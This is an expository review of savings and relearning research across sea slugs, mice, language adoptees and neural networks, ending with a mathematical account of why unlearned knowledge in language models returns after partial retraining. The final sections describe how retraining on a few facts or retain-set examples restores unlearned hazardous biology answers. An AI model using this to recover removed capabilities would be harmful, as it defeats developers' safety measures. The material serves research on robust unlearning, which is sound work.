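An animal needs new gene activity to form a long-term memory. In *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure*, Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) reasoned that relearning should set off much the same gene activity as the original learning if it rebuilds a decayed memory, but different activity if it only restores access to one that survives. They tested this in the sea slug *Aplysia californica* and registered their analysis plan before measuring gene activity.

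The slug pulls in its siphon, a tube through which it expels water, when it feels a weak shock to the tail. After four rounds of painful shocks to one side of its body, it keeps the siphon withdrawn for longer when the weak shock comes on that side. Most slugs lose this sensitisation within a week. Two moderate shocks to the middle of the tail then bring it back for at least a day, although they have only a brief effect in untrained slugs. The sensitisation returns only on the side that was originally trained. Shocks to the middle of the tail don't indicate which side that was, so the slug must have retained that information.

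Rosiles and colleagues compared three groups on the same day:

- **New memory:** slugs trained one day earlier.
- **Forgotten memory:** slugs trained eight days earlier that no longer showed sensitisation.
- **Reminded memory:** slugs trained eight days earlier that had forgotten, then received the reminder on day seven.

Each group provided eight samples, each combining tissue from two slugs. The researchers measured transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of active genes, in nerve clusters that help store the sensitisation. They compared the trained side of the body with the untrained side.

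In the new-memory group, 148 transcripts had clearly changed, but none had in the forgotten or reminded groups. Across those 148 transcripts, the changes in the new-memory and reminded groups had a correlation of 0.04 (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.20), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The changes in the new-memory group had a correlation of 0.95 with those in slugs that the laboratory had trained for an earlier experiment, so the method could detect a match. Rosiles and colleagues conclude that the slugs' forgetting was a failure of retrieval.

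The result is less clear-cut than the figure of 0.04 suggests. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlation to 0.36, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). But the corrected correlation between new and forgotten memories was 0.31, so the reminder added almost nothing. The researchers also repeated the analysis in 528 variations, and none showed an increase of at least 0.25, the threshold they had set in advance for modest support for decay.

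The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was less sensitive than they had planned. The screen missed a gene that a separate test had shown to be more active in the reminded slugs. The reminder also restored a weaker response than fresh training produced. The two sides of the body differed by 3.0 seconds in the reminded slugs and 6.4 seconds in the newly trained ones. Rebuilding a smaller memory from remnants might need less gene activity, perhaps too little to detect.

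### When gene activity fades before the memory

A later experiment by the same team shows that gene activity is a poor guide to how much memory is left. Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization*, measured slugs five days after training, when about half the sensitisation remained. They examined 1,198 transcripts that earlier work had found to be strongly changed one day after training. None was still clearly changed, and on average the changes were less than a tenth as strong as they had been at one day. The same was true of the slugs that had forgotten least, which had lost only 17 percent of their sensitisation.

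The 2020 experiment still counts against the idea that a reminder rebuilds a memory by repeating the whole process of first storage. Newly trained slugs show a large gene response after a day, but the reminded slugs did not. This does not establish that their original memory was intact, because slugs with a strong memory on day five had no clear gene response either. These measurements therefore cannot distinguish an intact trace from a decayed one.

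A slug might also rebuild a memory without a broad gene response. Rosiles and colleagues suggest that proteins at the synapse that can keep themselves in an altered state might maintain a memory without continuing gene activity. If so, similar processes could perhaps strengthen a weakened memory. Alternatively, the necessary gene activity might continue in only a few cells, and measurements of a whole nerve cluster might miss it. Such measurements could also miss the gene activity involved in rebuilding a memory after a reminder.

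A large gene response would not have proved that the memory had decayed either, because restoring access to it can itself require new proteins, as it did in the mice with Alzheimer's-like disease.

Rosiles and colleagues propose an account that combines the two. Training makes the slug's neurons form new connections and also strengthens their synapses, and the connections outlast the extra strength. A reminder might then rebuild the strength and restore access to information held in the connections. This is close to the explanation Tonegawa's group gives for silent engrams in mice. It makes the testable prediction that a general increase in neural activity, with no new lesson, should bring the sensitisation back.

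They also raise the possibility that the memory is actively suppressed. Training causes a long-lasting increase in the RNA for FMRFamide, a signalling molecule that inhibits the neurons involved in the memory. If FMRFamide prevents recall, blocking it should restore the response without any rebuilding.

Blocking gene activity just before the reminder would test more directly whether it is needed, and the team had begun planning this experiment in 2020. If the response still returned for a day, new gene activity would not be necessary for its return. Researchers would also need to measure the synapses before and after the reminder to learn how much of the original trace survived.

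### When a silent engram affects new learning

A memory that an animal cannot recall may also change how it learns something else. In the 2026 preprint *Silent hippocampal engrams shape future memory processing*, Choucry, Abdou and Inokuchi trained mice on a task that tests memory for objects and their locations. They followed the engram from an early stage, when the mice could recall the memory, to a silent stage, when they could not. The mice experienced a weaker, modified version of the original event at one of these stages.

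When the old engram was silent, the mice consolidated the new event better, and more of the old engram's neurons reactivated during that event. To check that the engram's state mattered and not just the passage of time, the researchers manipulated that state in both directions, which reversed the effect on the second memory. Artificially prolonging the early stage also reversed this effect.

This differs from savings in the usual sense, because the mice were learning a changed event and the researchers measured how well the new memory lasted, not how quickly the mice learned. But it does show that an engram can influence learning even when the animal cannot recall the memory. It also complicates the idea that a stronger memory always helps more. In Murre and Chessa's model, relearning becomes slower as a memory weakens, but in these mice, a memory they could no longer recall helped more than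 one they could still recall.

One possible explanation is that a mouse that still remembers the original event treats the modified version as familiar and learns less from it. Another is that the new event uses some of the same neurons, as the increased activity of the old engram suggests. In either case, how well an animal learns related material is not a reliable measure of how much of the old memory remains.

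## Faster relearning in neural networks

Nelson had to build his control items out of forgotten pairs because he couldn't compare a person with an otherwise identical one who had never learned the lost material. Researchers can train such a control for a neural network, but they have to decide what counts as "otherwise identical", and that choice changes how much savings they find.

### Sums that a network seemed to unlearn

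Neural network researchers took up savings through an argument about forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums containing a 1, such as 1 + 3, and then on sums containing a 2. After two passes through the new sums, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell from 100 percent to 30 percent. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference and argued that such networks might not be able to model human memory, since people almost never unlearn anything so completely.

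Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and found the same forgetting. After 40 epochs of training on the 1's and 40 on the 2's, it got 12.5 percent of the 1's right. They then trained it on a mixture of the old sums and new ones containing a 3. It got 86.3 percent of the old sums right after three epochs and 97.5 percent after five. Its average error on them after those five epochs was 0.11, lower than the 0.144 it reached after 15 epochs of first learning them. By Ebbinghaus's formula, this is a savings of at least two-thirds, measured in epochs.

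Over the same five epochs, however, the network did about as well on the 3's, which it had never practised. It had already spent 80 epochs learning to add, which helped with any sum, so the old sums had almost no early advantage over new ones. Only across the first 25 epochs did the network make significantly fewer errors on the 1's than on the 3's. Hetherington and Seidenberg also trained fresh networks on both sets from the start and found no reliable difference, so the 1's were not simply easier.

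They concluded that the network had not completely unlearned the 1's and that the collapse was due in large part to teaching in strict blocks. When they phased new sums in and old ones out gradually, the network still got 91 percent of the 1's right 35 epochs after it had last practised them. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 paper, describes relearning time as the usual measure of forgetting in such networks. But relearning time alone does not distinguish memory from the effects of general practice.

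### One fact, three histories

A language model may learn a fact it has never learned before faster if its training already included the name, the answer or questions of the same form. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) separated these effects from memory for the fact itself.

Zhou invented 576 facts about six properties, with eight possible answers for each property. One fact was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou discarded any fact for which the untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the intended answer first. Copies of the model then read ten statements for each fact, in one of three versions:

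| History | Examples of what the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |

The control model was trained on "Myrorak" and "zoridium" as often as the learned model, but never together. Without this comparison, familiarity with the two words alone might explain faster relearning. The wrong-answer model was trained to complete statements about Myrorak's element, to test whether such practice speeds up relearning regardless of the answer given in training.

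Zhou assigned each fact to every role across different copies of the model, so that a few easy facts could not give one history an advantage. This stage ended only when every copy had learned its own statements to at least 90 percent accuracy. Zhou then trained every copy on about 3,000 further facts without repeating the old ones. At chosen points, Zhou retaught each old fact with two new statements and tested it with differently worded prompts.

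The measure compares the right answer only with the other possible answers for the same property. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer,

*q* = *p*(right answer) / Σ *p*(each of the eight answers)

L = log( *q* / (1 − *q*) )

L is about −1.9 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the eight answers, 0 if *q* is one half, and 2.2 if *q* is 0.9. Because L excludes all other words, a general change in the model's vocabulary or format does not affect it.

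An update is one adjustment of the weights. The gain after *u* updates of relearning is

gain(*u*) = L after *u* updates − L before relearning

Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, then compared the histories:

S = average over facts of (mean gain of the learned model − mean gain of the control model)

On 192 facts that Zhou had set aside for the final test, S was 0.177 nats, which means that relearning raised the odds of the right answer about 19 percent more in the learned model than in the control model. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats, and all three 95 percent confidence intervals were above zero.

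A separate run included all three histories. The learned model again gained more than the control model, by 0.170, though only two of the three intervals excluded zero. The wrong-answer model showed no advantage over the control model (−0.002). Practice with the question therefore probably doesn't explain the savings, but it could still have contributed. A model that has learned "queltrium" must also overcome that answer, which could cancel a benefit from practice. The wrong-answer model needed slightly more updates than the control model in all three repetitions, which suggests that the competing answer slowed it down. Zhou suggests a cleaner control that would expose the model to the question without consistently teaching it a competing answer.

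To express savings as a share of the updates needed to learn a new fact, Zhou also taught the model 192 facts that had not appeared in its training in any form. The median fact took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a *q* of 0.9. The learned model needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control model, or 18 percent of the number needed for a new fact. This percentage is less certain than S, and its interval included zero in one of the three repetitions. It also mixes two comparisons, because the 0.69 comes from a model already trained on the words, while the number for a new fact comes from facts whose names were new.

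The effect is also small and brief. It peaked at around two updates and had nearly vanished by 16, when all the models had learned the fact.

### Why the forgetting was only partial

Zhou measured these savings after 100 steps of training on new facts, when the learned model had not yet forgotten everything. The learned model's L for the right answer was still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than the control model's, a gap more than twice as large as S.

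Zhou looked for a point where the gap disappeared. Forgetting was deepest between steps 75 and 125, after which the old facts partly returned without any practice. Harsher training narrowed the gap to about 0.09, but the scores were closer only because neither model still worked. Both scored at chance and could no longer predict ordinary text.

The remaining gap matters because a fact's starting level can affect how quickly it improves. S subtracts the starting level from each gain but does not remove this effect. Before the model had trained on any new facts, S was −4.89 because the learned model had just mastered the old facts and had little left to gain, while the control model gained far more. Unlike Ebbinghaus's score, S is therefore strongly negative for material the learner still knows, and it can reveal hidden memory only after performance has fallen well below its ceiling.

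As a check, Zhou compared learned and control facts that had similar starting levels. The estimates rose to between 0.22 and 0.26, so the difference in starting levels probably did not create the savings. The comparison requires enough learned and control facts at the same starting level.

Between steps 50 and 250, S stayed between 0.18 and 0.21, although the performance gap shrank and then widened again. Over that range, the model's apparent forgetting was a poor predictor of how much faster it would relearn.

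Zhou originally planned to measure savings only once the learned and control models behaved alike. The distance between their probabilities for the eight answers had to fall below 0.03, but it never did. Zhou then found that two models with the same history but different random seeds were about 0.040 apart, so the threshold would have rejected even those. Anyone who wants to show that an unlearned model matches a retrained reference model faces the same problem, and should first measure how much two reference models differ.

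### Children who lost a language

Children adopted into a country with another language usually remember none of their first language as adults. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, tested whether such adults relearn its sounds faster than people who never knew the language learn them. They recruited 29 Dutch speakers who had been adopted from Korea and 29 matched controls who had grown up with Dutch.

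Korean has three versions of the consonant *t* where Dutch has one, and uses them to distinguish the words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask". *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) describes 13 training sessions over 10 to 12 days. Adoptees and controls began equally poor at telling the consonants apart, but the adoptees improved faster, especially in the first half of the training. Those adopted at three to five months had as large an advantage as those adopted at 17 months or older.

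The adoptees' advantage seems to depend on knowledge of Korean, not on a general skill at learning speech sounds gained from starting a new language early in life. Such a skill should also have helped them learn unfamiliar sounds faster. But in *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure to more than one language*, Korean adoptees did no better than Dutch controls at learning a Japanese distinction between long and short sounds. *Enhanced processing of a lost language* reports that the adoptees were also no better at judging whether two sounds were the same.

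Brain recordings also suggest that a lost first language leaves lasting traces. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) studied children adopted from China into French-speaking families at about 13 months. The children had heard no Chinese for 12.6 years on average, but when they listened to Chinese tones, their brain activity resembled that of people who spoke both Chinese and French. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* reports a similar result for Chinese adoptees in Sweden after more than 15 years.

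The advantage is not always visible. Choi and colleagues cite a study of people who had been learning Korean for about two years, in which adoptees perceived its sounds no better than other students. Savings may show only at the start of relearning, as in Zhou's models. The evidence on pronunciation is also weaker. After the adoptees and controls were trained, Korean listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately, but speakers varied so much that the difference was not reliable in an analysis across speakers.

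### Speech models that lost a language

Many researchers attribute such lasting traces to a critical period, a stage early in life when the brain is unusually changeable. Studies of adoptees cannot test this, because every adoptee was young when they heard their first language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) therefore recreated the adoptees' experience in speech recognition networks, which do not mature. Training often ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. The researchers left out this step because it could also preserve early learning.

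Their networks had 109 million weights and learned to transcribe recordings. In the main example, a network trained on German for 8,400 updates and then abruptly switched to French. The researchers measured how often it correctly predicted the next piece of a word from the recording and the preceding text. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy in German fell to 25.9 percent. Shuffling the audio barely changed this (25.4 percent), so the network was by then predicting from the text alone. In French, it ended up about as accurate as networks trained only on French (93.6 and 93.7 percent).

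A speech network has an encoder, which processes the audio, and a decoder, which produces the text. To test German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the decoder of a network trained only on German. The fall to chance shows that this decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder might still have held information about German.

Plantinga and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify German speech sounds from the encoder's activations. The classifier did better on networks that had once learned German than on French-only networks. This advantage was largest in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, shrank in higher layers and disappeared in the last four. They also compared which recordings produced similar activations and found traces of German mainly in the first four layers. These traces stopped fading after about 15,000 updates of French.

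The researchers then taught German to all the networks until they reached 70 percent accuracy. Networks that had once learned German needed 14.3 percent fewer updates than French-only networks.

Some of this saving could come from having learned any earlier language, particularly a related one. To test this, the researchers trained other networks on English before French. The German-first networks relearned German in 12.8 percent fewer updates than the English-first networks needed to learn it. If a French-only network needs 100 updates, a German-first network needs 85.7, and the 12.8 percent difference implies that an English-first network needs about 98.3. Early English therefore explains less than two of the 14.3 updates saved, and the rest depends on having learned German. Comparing activations separated the two effects less clearly, giving a trace of 8.3 percent after German and 6.3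 percent after English, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

To test whether the early layers caused the faster relearning, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between German-first and French-only networks. They let the joins between swapped and original layers adjust for 2,000 updates before teaching German. Swapping the first four layers left the smallest difference in relearning speed. The researchers write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they claim only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it. The weaker claim is safer, and it still means that the early layers caused much of the faster relearning.

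These layers process basic features of sound, so what survived there is unlikely to include German words or grammar. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that such features last because everything in the higher layers depends on them. The speech networks relearned German faster but still had to be taught it, whereas the invented authors' names returned in language models after training on text that did not contain them.

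The results also show that early experience can leave lasting traces without a critical period. They don't rule out a critical period in people, because a child's brain may add effects of its own.

### Which learner to compare with

The same relearning can give very different savings scores depending on the comparison:

| Relearned material | Compared with | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with a 1 | The network's own first learning | At least 67% |
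| Sums with a 1 | New sums, over the first five epochs | About zero |
| Invented facts | A model that knew the same words | 18% |
| Invented facts | A model that had learned a wrong answer | 24% |
| German | A network that had learned only French | 14.3% |
| German | A network that had learned English, then French | 12.8% |

General practice can exaggerate the apparent effect of memory when relearning is compared with first learning. In Plantinga and colleagues' experiments, networks trained first on German, with no earlier training in French, needed 30 percent fewer updates to reach 80 percent accuracy in French than networks that started with French. If the researchers had compared relearning German with learning it the first time, a similar benefit would have looked like memory of German. The training schedules also differed, with the step size reaching its full value after 1,000 updates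 during relearning and after 12,000 during first learning.

A badly chosen control can also inflate savings. Zhou's figure rises to 24 percent when the control is the wrong-answer model, partly because the competing answer slows that model's learning, so Zhou treats 24 percent as an upper limit.

For deletion, the right comparison is with the retrained reference model. If a developer has to remove only the fact about Myrorak's element, the retrained model's training data would still include other text about Myrorak and zoridium, so Zhou's control history comes close to the right reference. If the developer has to remove everything about Myrorak, that data should not include the name.

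If the forget set is all the German recordings, the reference is the French-only network and the relevant figure is 14.3 percent. This figure includes the small benefit that English could have provided. Strict deletion requires removing all influence of the German data, including any general skill the network gained from it. The 12.8 percent figure indicates whether the network kept something specific to German. For capabilities, Zhou cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who compared an unlearned model's relearning with that of a model that had never had the capability but behaved similarly beforehand.

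In all these experiments, the networks forgot as a side effect of learning something else. The savings figures therefore don't predict how much a particular unlearning method leaves behind.

### Facts that stay probable after the answers fail

Besides relearning, researchers can look for a fact that a model no longer gives as an answer by examining the model's output probabilities. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, 20 invented facts one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs the model trained on the same statement repeated in two formats, and in others on 24 varied examples of each fact.

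After learning the last fact, the model answered 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts correctly if it had learned by repetition, and 46 percent if it had learned from varied examples. A further experiment showed that this difference came mostly from how the later facts were taught. Using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect.

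The researchers also tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact. They measured its gain from the original model to the point just after the model had learned the fact. Across three runs, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition. In the median case, the sentence kept 69 percent of that gain.

In these cases, 68.8 percent of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes such knowledge as "stored but question-keyed", meaning that later lessons redirect the questions that used to retrieve it. The explanation resembles the interference account of amnesia in animals.

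Measuring the probability of a complete sentence is closer to recognition than to recall, because the test supplies the answer. It can therefore detect information that the model does not produce when asked. But the zero point is the original model, which had learned none of the 20 facts. Training on 19 of them could make any short statement about an invented thing more probable, including one the model had never seen. A better zero point would be a model that had learned every fact except the one being tested.

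It is also uncertain whether the model was otherwise working normally. After it was taught 20 facts through varied examples, its average score on unrelated tests fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. It could still answer 77.4 percent of the harder questions about the facts when the relevant fact was in the prompt, so it had not lost the ability to use them. However, both results come from the runs with varied examples, not the runs with repetition that produced the 54 failures.

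O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence for lost access indirect because they did not recover the forgotten facts or identify what blocked them. Researchers could use Zhou's method to test this further by reteaching the model the 54 facts alongside matched facts it had never learned, and checking whether the remaining probability makes relearning faster.

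## Why relearning a part can bring back the rest

In several unlearning experiments, retraining a model on some of its lost material also restored material that was not in the retraining data. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described this effect in a small network in 1986. The explanation that grew out of their work represents all of a network's weights as one point in space and is based on the directions in which forgetting and relearning move that point.

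### Restoring ninety associations by practising ten

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network with about 2,000 connections on 100 associations. Each paired two random strings of ten zeros and ones, so no rule linked one association to the next. After 1,300 passes, the network had learned them all. Hinton and Plaut then trained it on five new associations, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The result held even when they retrained the network on only ten associations and tested the other 90.

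Every connection in this network had two weights that were added together. The slow weight held lasting knowledge, while the fast one learned quickly and then faded. During retraining, the fast weights cancelled the damage that the new associations had done to the slow ones. Hinton and Plaut compare this to sharpening blurred photographs. Someone who has a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene can work out how to correct the blur, then apply that correction to every other picture from the camera that took the blurred one. But the recovery does not depend on fast weights, and Hinton and Plaut's analysis applies equally to a network with one weight per connection.

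One explanation for the recovery is that the associations share connections, so practising some of them pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which helps the others recover.

Hinton and Plaut predicted the same effect in people, as long as the brain uses the same neurons for both sets of associations, but they knew of no well-controlled study of it. They also warned that the practised answers might compete with the unpractised ones and mask the improvement.

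### Letters on a scrambled keyboard

In 2001 the psychologist James Stone, with Hunkin and Hornby, reported an experiment of this kind. People learned the positions of letters on a keyboard with an unusual layout. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions and got better at the others too. Stone and Jupp (2007) named this effect in the title of their paper, *Free-Lunch Learning*. They report that people recovered less in a control condition that corresponds to learning a new set of associations, so general practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

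Other research suggests the opposite. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, tested four computer models of memory that learn each item separately and add it to what is already there. In these additive models, relearning some items impairs memory of the rest. In models like Hinton and Plaut's, which adjust their weights to do well on a whole set of items, relearning some items improves memory of the others. A new study broadly supported the additive models.

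Showing people part of a list they have learned can also make them worse at recalling the rest. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, mention an exception that resembles the keyboard task. People recalled a row of words better when the cue words were in their original places than when they were elsewhere. Findings may disagree partly because studies use very different materials, and some test recall while others test recognition. The keyboard experiment shows that relearning a part can bring back the rest in people, but not how common this is.

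### The linear case

Stone and Jupp proved in 2007 that the effect must occur, on average, in a very simple network. It has *n* weights, one output and no layers in between. Each item consists of an input **x**, which is a list of *n* numbers, and a target *d*. To answer, the network multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, written **w** · **x**. Its squared error on the item is

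(*d* − **w** · **x**)²

The network learns two sets of items. As long as there are no more items than weights, some setting of the weights, **w**₀, solves them all. Forgetting then adds a random displacement **v**, so the weights become **w**₀ + **v**. For an item with input **x** and correct answer *d*, the network now outputs *d* + **v** · **x**, so the squared error is (**v** · **x**)².

Next, the network relearns set 2 only. Each training step adds multiples of the set 2 inputs to the weights, so the weights can move only in directions that combine those inputs. This divides the displacement into two parts:

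**v** = **v**ᵢₙ + **v**ₒᵤₜ

Here **v**ᵢₙ is a combination of set 2 inputs, and **v**ₒᵤₜ is at right angles to all of them. Since **v**ₒᵤₜ · **x** = 0 for every item in set 2, **v**ₒᵤₜ causes no errors there, and training doesn't change it. All the errors on set 2 come from **v**ᵢₙ, so training removes **v**ᵢₙ. This projects the weights onto the nearest point that solves set 2, **w**₀ + **v**ₒᵤₜ.

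If set 2 has *n*₂ items, their inputs span *n*₂ of the *n* dimensions of weight space. A random displacement has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in every dimension, so relearning removes the fraction *n*₂/*n*. If the set 1 inputs also point in random directions, their expected squared error shrinks in the same proportion:

expected error after = (1 − *n*₂/*n*) · expected error before

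Suppose a network with 100 weights learns 100 items, forgets them, and then relearns 30. If the expected error on each of the other 70 was 1.00 after forgetting, it falls to 0.70 without further practice on them.

Individual networks can do better or worse than this. With two weights and two items, relearning one item improves the other only 68 percent of the time. That probability approaches 100 percent as the number of weights grows, if the proportion of items in each set stays the same. When Stone and Jupp simulated networks with 100 weights and retrained them on half the items, the average improvement on the others was close to the predicted one half. But the number of relearned items has to grow in proportion to the size of the network to have the same effect. Relearning 90 items removes 90 percent of the error in a network with 100 weights but only 9 percent in one with 1,000.

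### When inputs overlap

Relearning has no effect on set 1 if every set 1 input is at right angles to every set 2 input, because **v**ᵢₙ · **x** = 0 for each set 1 item and removing **v**ᵢₙ changes none of the answers. This would happen, for example, if set 1 used only the first 50 weights and set 2 only the last 50. Hinton and Plaut note that after enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, which would weaken the effect.

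Random inputs with positive and negative entries are almost at right angles in a large network, so relearning one item does little for another. Strings of zeros and ones overlap more. For these, Hinton and Plaut calculated that at the start of retraining, practising one item helps another a quarter as much, on average, as practising that other item directly. With 50 practised items, the expected ratio is

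(improvement in an unpractised item) / (improvement in a practised item) = (50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

That fits the near-equal improvement in their larger network, although the calculation assumes a network with no middle layer. The ratio falls as retraining continues, because the practised items keep improving after the others have stopped.

### A network that never learned the rest

A network that never learned set 1 has no knowledge of it to recover. If the set 1 targets are independent of everything else the network learns, its answers are unrelated to those targets both before and after training on set 2, so on average they don't improve.

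Squared error can hide this. Suppose that the targets in the example have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that a second network learned only the 30 items before the same kind of random displacement. By the same algebra, its expected error on each of the other 70 items is about 2.43, and relearning the 30 lowers it to 2.13. The network that had learned all 100 also improves by 0.30, but the second network improves only because its wrong answers get smaller. Its error is still above the 1.00 it would get by answering zero every time. The correlation between answers and targets distinguishes the two networks. It rises from 0.71 to 0.77 in the network that had learned all 100 items and stays at zero in the one that had learned only the 30. A blank network, which starts by answering zero to everything, gets worse at the other 70 as it learns the 30, with its error rising from 1.00 to about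 1.43.

In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, Atkins and Murre (1998) distinguish recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. They found recovery without generalisation in networks with a middle layer. The network recovered more the further its weights moved back towards their old values.

### The direction of forgetting

Moving the weights back towards their old values is not always enough to bring back the rest. In their 2008 paper, Stone and Jupp kept the linear network but replaced the random displacement with decay, multiplying every weight by the same factor *r*. In networks with 100 weights and 100 items, relearning half the items then raised the expected error on each of the others by about (1 − *r*)². If all the weights shrink by half, the expected error on each item after forgetting is 0.25, and relearning half the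 items raises it to about 0.50 for each of the others.

The weights end up closer to **w**₀ in this case, but the part that relearning restores depends only on the inputs and targets of set 2, so it acts as noise for set 1. Relearning can remove the noise that random drift adds to the right answer, but decay weakens the right answer itself.

Relearning set 2 can also restore set 1 perfectly. This happens when the whole displacement is a combination of set 2 inputs, so that **v**ₒᵤₜ is zero. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, shows that such starting points exist whenever the network has enough weights for both sets.

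Forgetting caused by new training has a direction too, and it matters how that direction relates to later training. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a network like Hinton and Plaut's on 100 associations, disturbed its weights, and then trained it on five unrelated associations. They did this 380 times with each type of disturbance:

| Cause of forgetting | Runs better at the old task after one pass | Later passes |
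|---|---|---|
| Training on five other associations | 63.4% | Under half after the fifth pass |
| Random noise of similar size | 65.3% | Over half through all 50 passes |

Even unrelated training can bring back some performance on the old task, but the benefit was short-lived when earlier training had caused the forgetting. Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved but did not count how much they improved.

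### Why a few facts can restore many

Machine unlearning is very different from random drift, because developers choose the displacement to damage the forget set and spare the retain set. The formula for random drift also fails badly for large models. Deeb and Roger retrained a model with 8 billion weights on 628 independent facts. The fraction *n*₂/*n* was less than a hundred-thousandth of 1 percent, yet accuracy on the facts they had left out of the retraining mostly recovered.

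The linear model can produce such a large recovery if the displacement affects all the facts through something their inputs share. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe the input for fact *i* as

**x**ᵢ = √*c* · **μ** + √(1 − *c*) · **e**ᵢ

where **μ** is a direction common to all the facts, **e**ᵢ is specific to one fact, and *c* sets how much they share. Suppose that unlearning moves the weights along **μ**. Every fact then has the same error, and relearning any of them reduces it for all. If the specific parts are at right angles to **μ** and to one another, the projection from the linear case shows that relearning *m* facts multiplies the squared error on the others by

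((1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* + *mc*))²

With *c* = 0.1 and 30 relearned facts, this comes to 0.05, so about 95 percent of the error disappears, however many weights the network has. A shared displacement could therefore explain why relearning a few hundred facts restored others in Deeb and Roger's experiment. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and confirming it would require measuring the weight changes.

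### Recovery from material the model still knows

Recovery after retraining on the retain set is harder for the linear theory to explain. Each item changes the weights in proportion to its error. If the network still answers every retained item perfectly after unlearning, the errors are all zero, so the weights don't change and a linear network recovers nothing. Real networks, however, do recover unlearned knowledge this way. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites a case in which five retain-set examples raised accuracy on unlearned biology questions from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the original 64.4.

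The simplest inference is that the retain set was not perfectly preserved. A model can give the right answer with less confidence than before, and its loss on ordinary text never reaches zero, so training still has something to correct. In gradient difference, that correction may even point towards the forgotten material. If a developer runs this method until its push to raise the loss on the forget set *F* balances its push, weighted by α, to lower the loss on the retain set *R*, then

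gradient of loss on *F* = α · gradient of loss on *R*

and the two gradients point the same way. When someone later trains the model on *R* alone, the first small step that lowers the loss on *R* also lowers the loss on *F*. This argument assumes that training reached a balance, and it says nothing about later steps, so it cannot explain a nearly complete recovery by itself.

Nonlinear networks can also keep giving correct answers even when their internal states have shifted, as Palit and colleagues observed in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a small language model on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B, each with its own list of possible hometowns, employers and other attributes. They then trained it on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. Recall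 of B stayed mostly intact.

Training first pushed the internal states for every old fact in the same direction, towards B's list, because all the new answers were on that list. This hid A's answers but barely changed how the states for A's facts differed from one another. Normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length, reversed the shift. At a fixed length, a larger shared part means a smaller part specific to each fact. Once the network had learned the new facts individually, the shared part interfered with them, so training reduced it and A's answers came back. A's answers never came back in a minimal version without normalisation.

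When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the model's outputs for A, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, they largely reversed the collapse by removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

In the minimal version, B's internal states had also shifted, but the network still answered correctly because the shift favoured B's list. High accuracy on a retain set could hide the same kind of shift after unlearning. Training on questions the model already answers correctly might then undo the shift and uncover the forgotten answers. This too is an inference, since Palit and colleagues did not test an unlearning method. Further training also does not always reverse a shift. When they taught OLMo the manufacturers of real products,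 the old facts stayed hidden. They suggest that the shift remained useful because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer.

If shared displacements cause the recovery, a model should resist relearning best when unlearning has mainly changed weights that the retained material does not depend on. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure based on this idea, because a large overall change in the weights can give a false impression of safety. A model scores as more resistant if unlearning concentrated on weights critical to the forget set and avoided those critical to the retain set.

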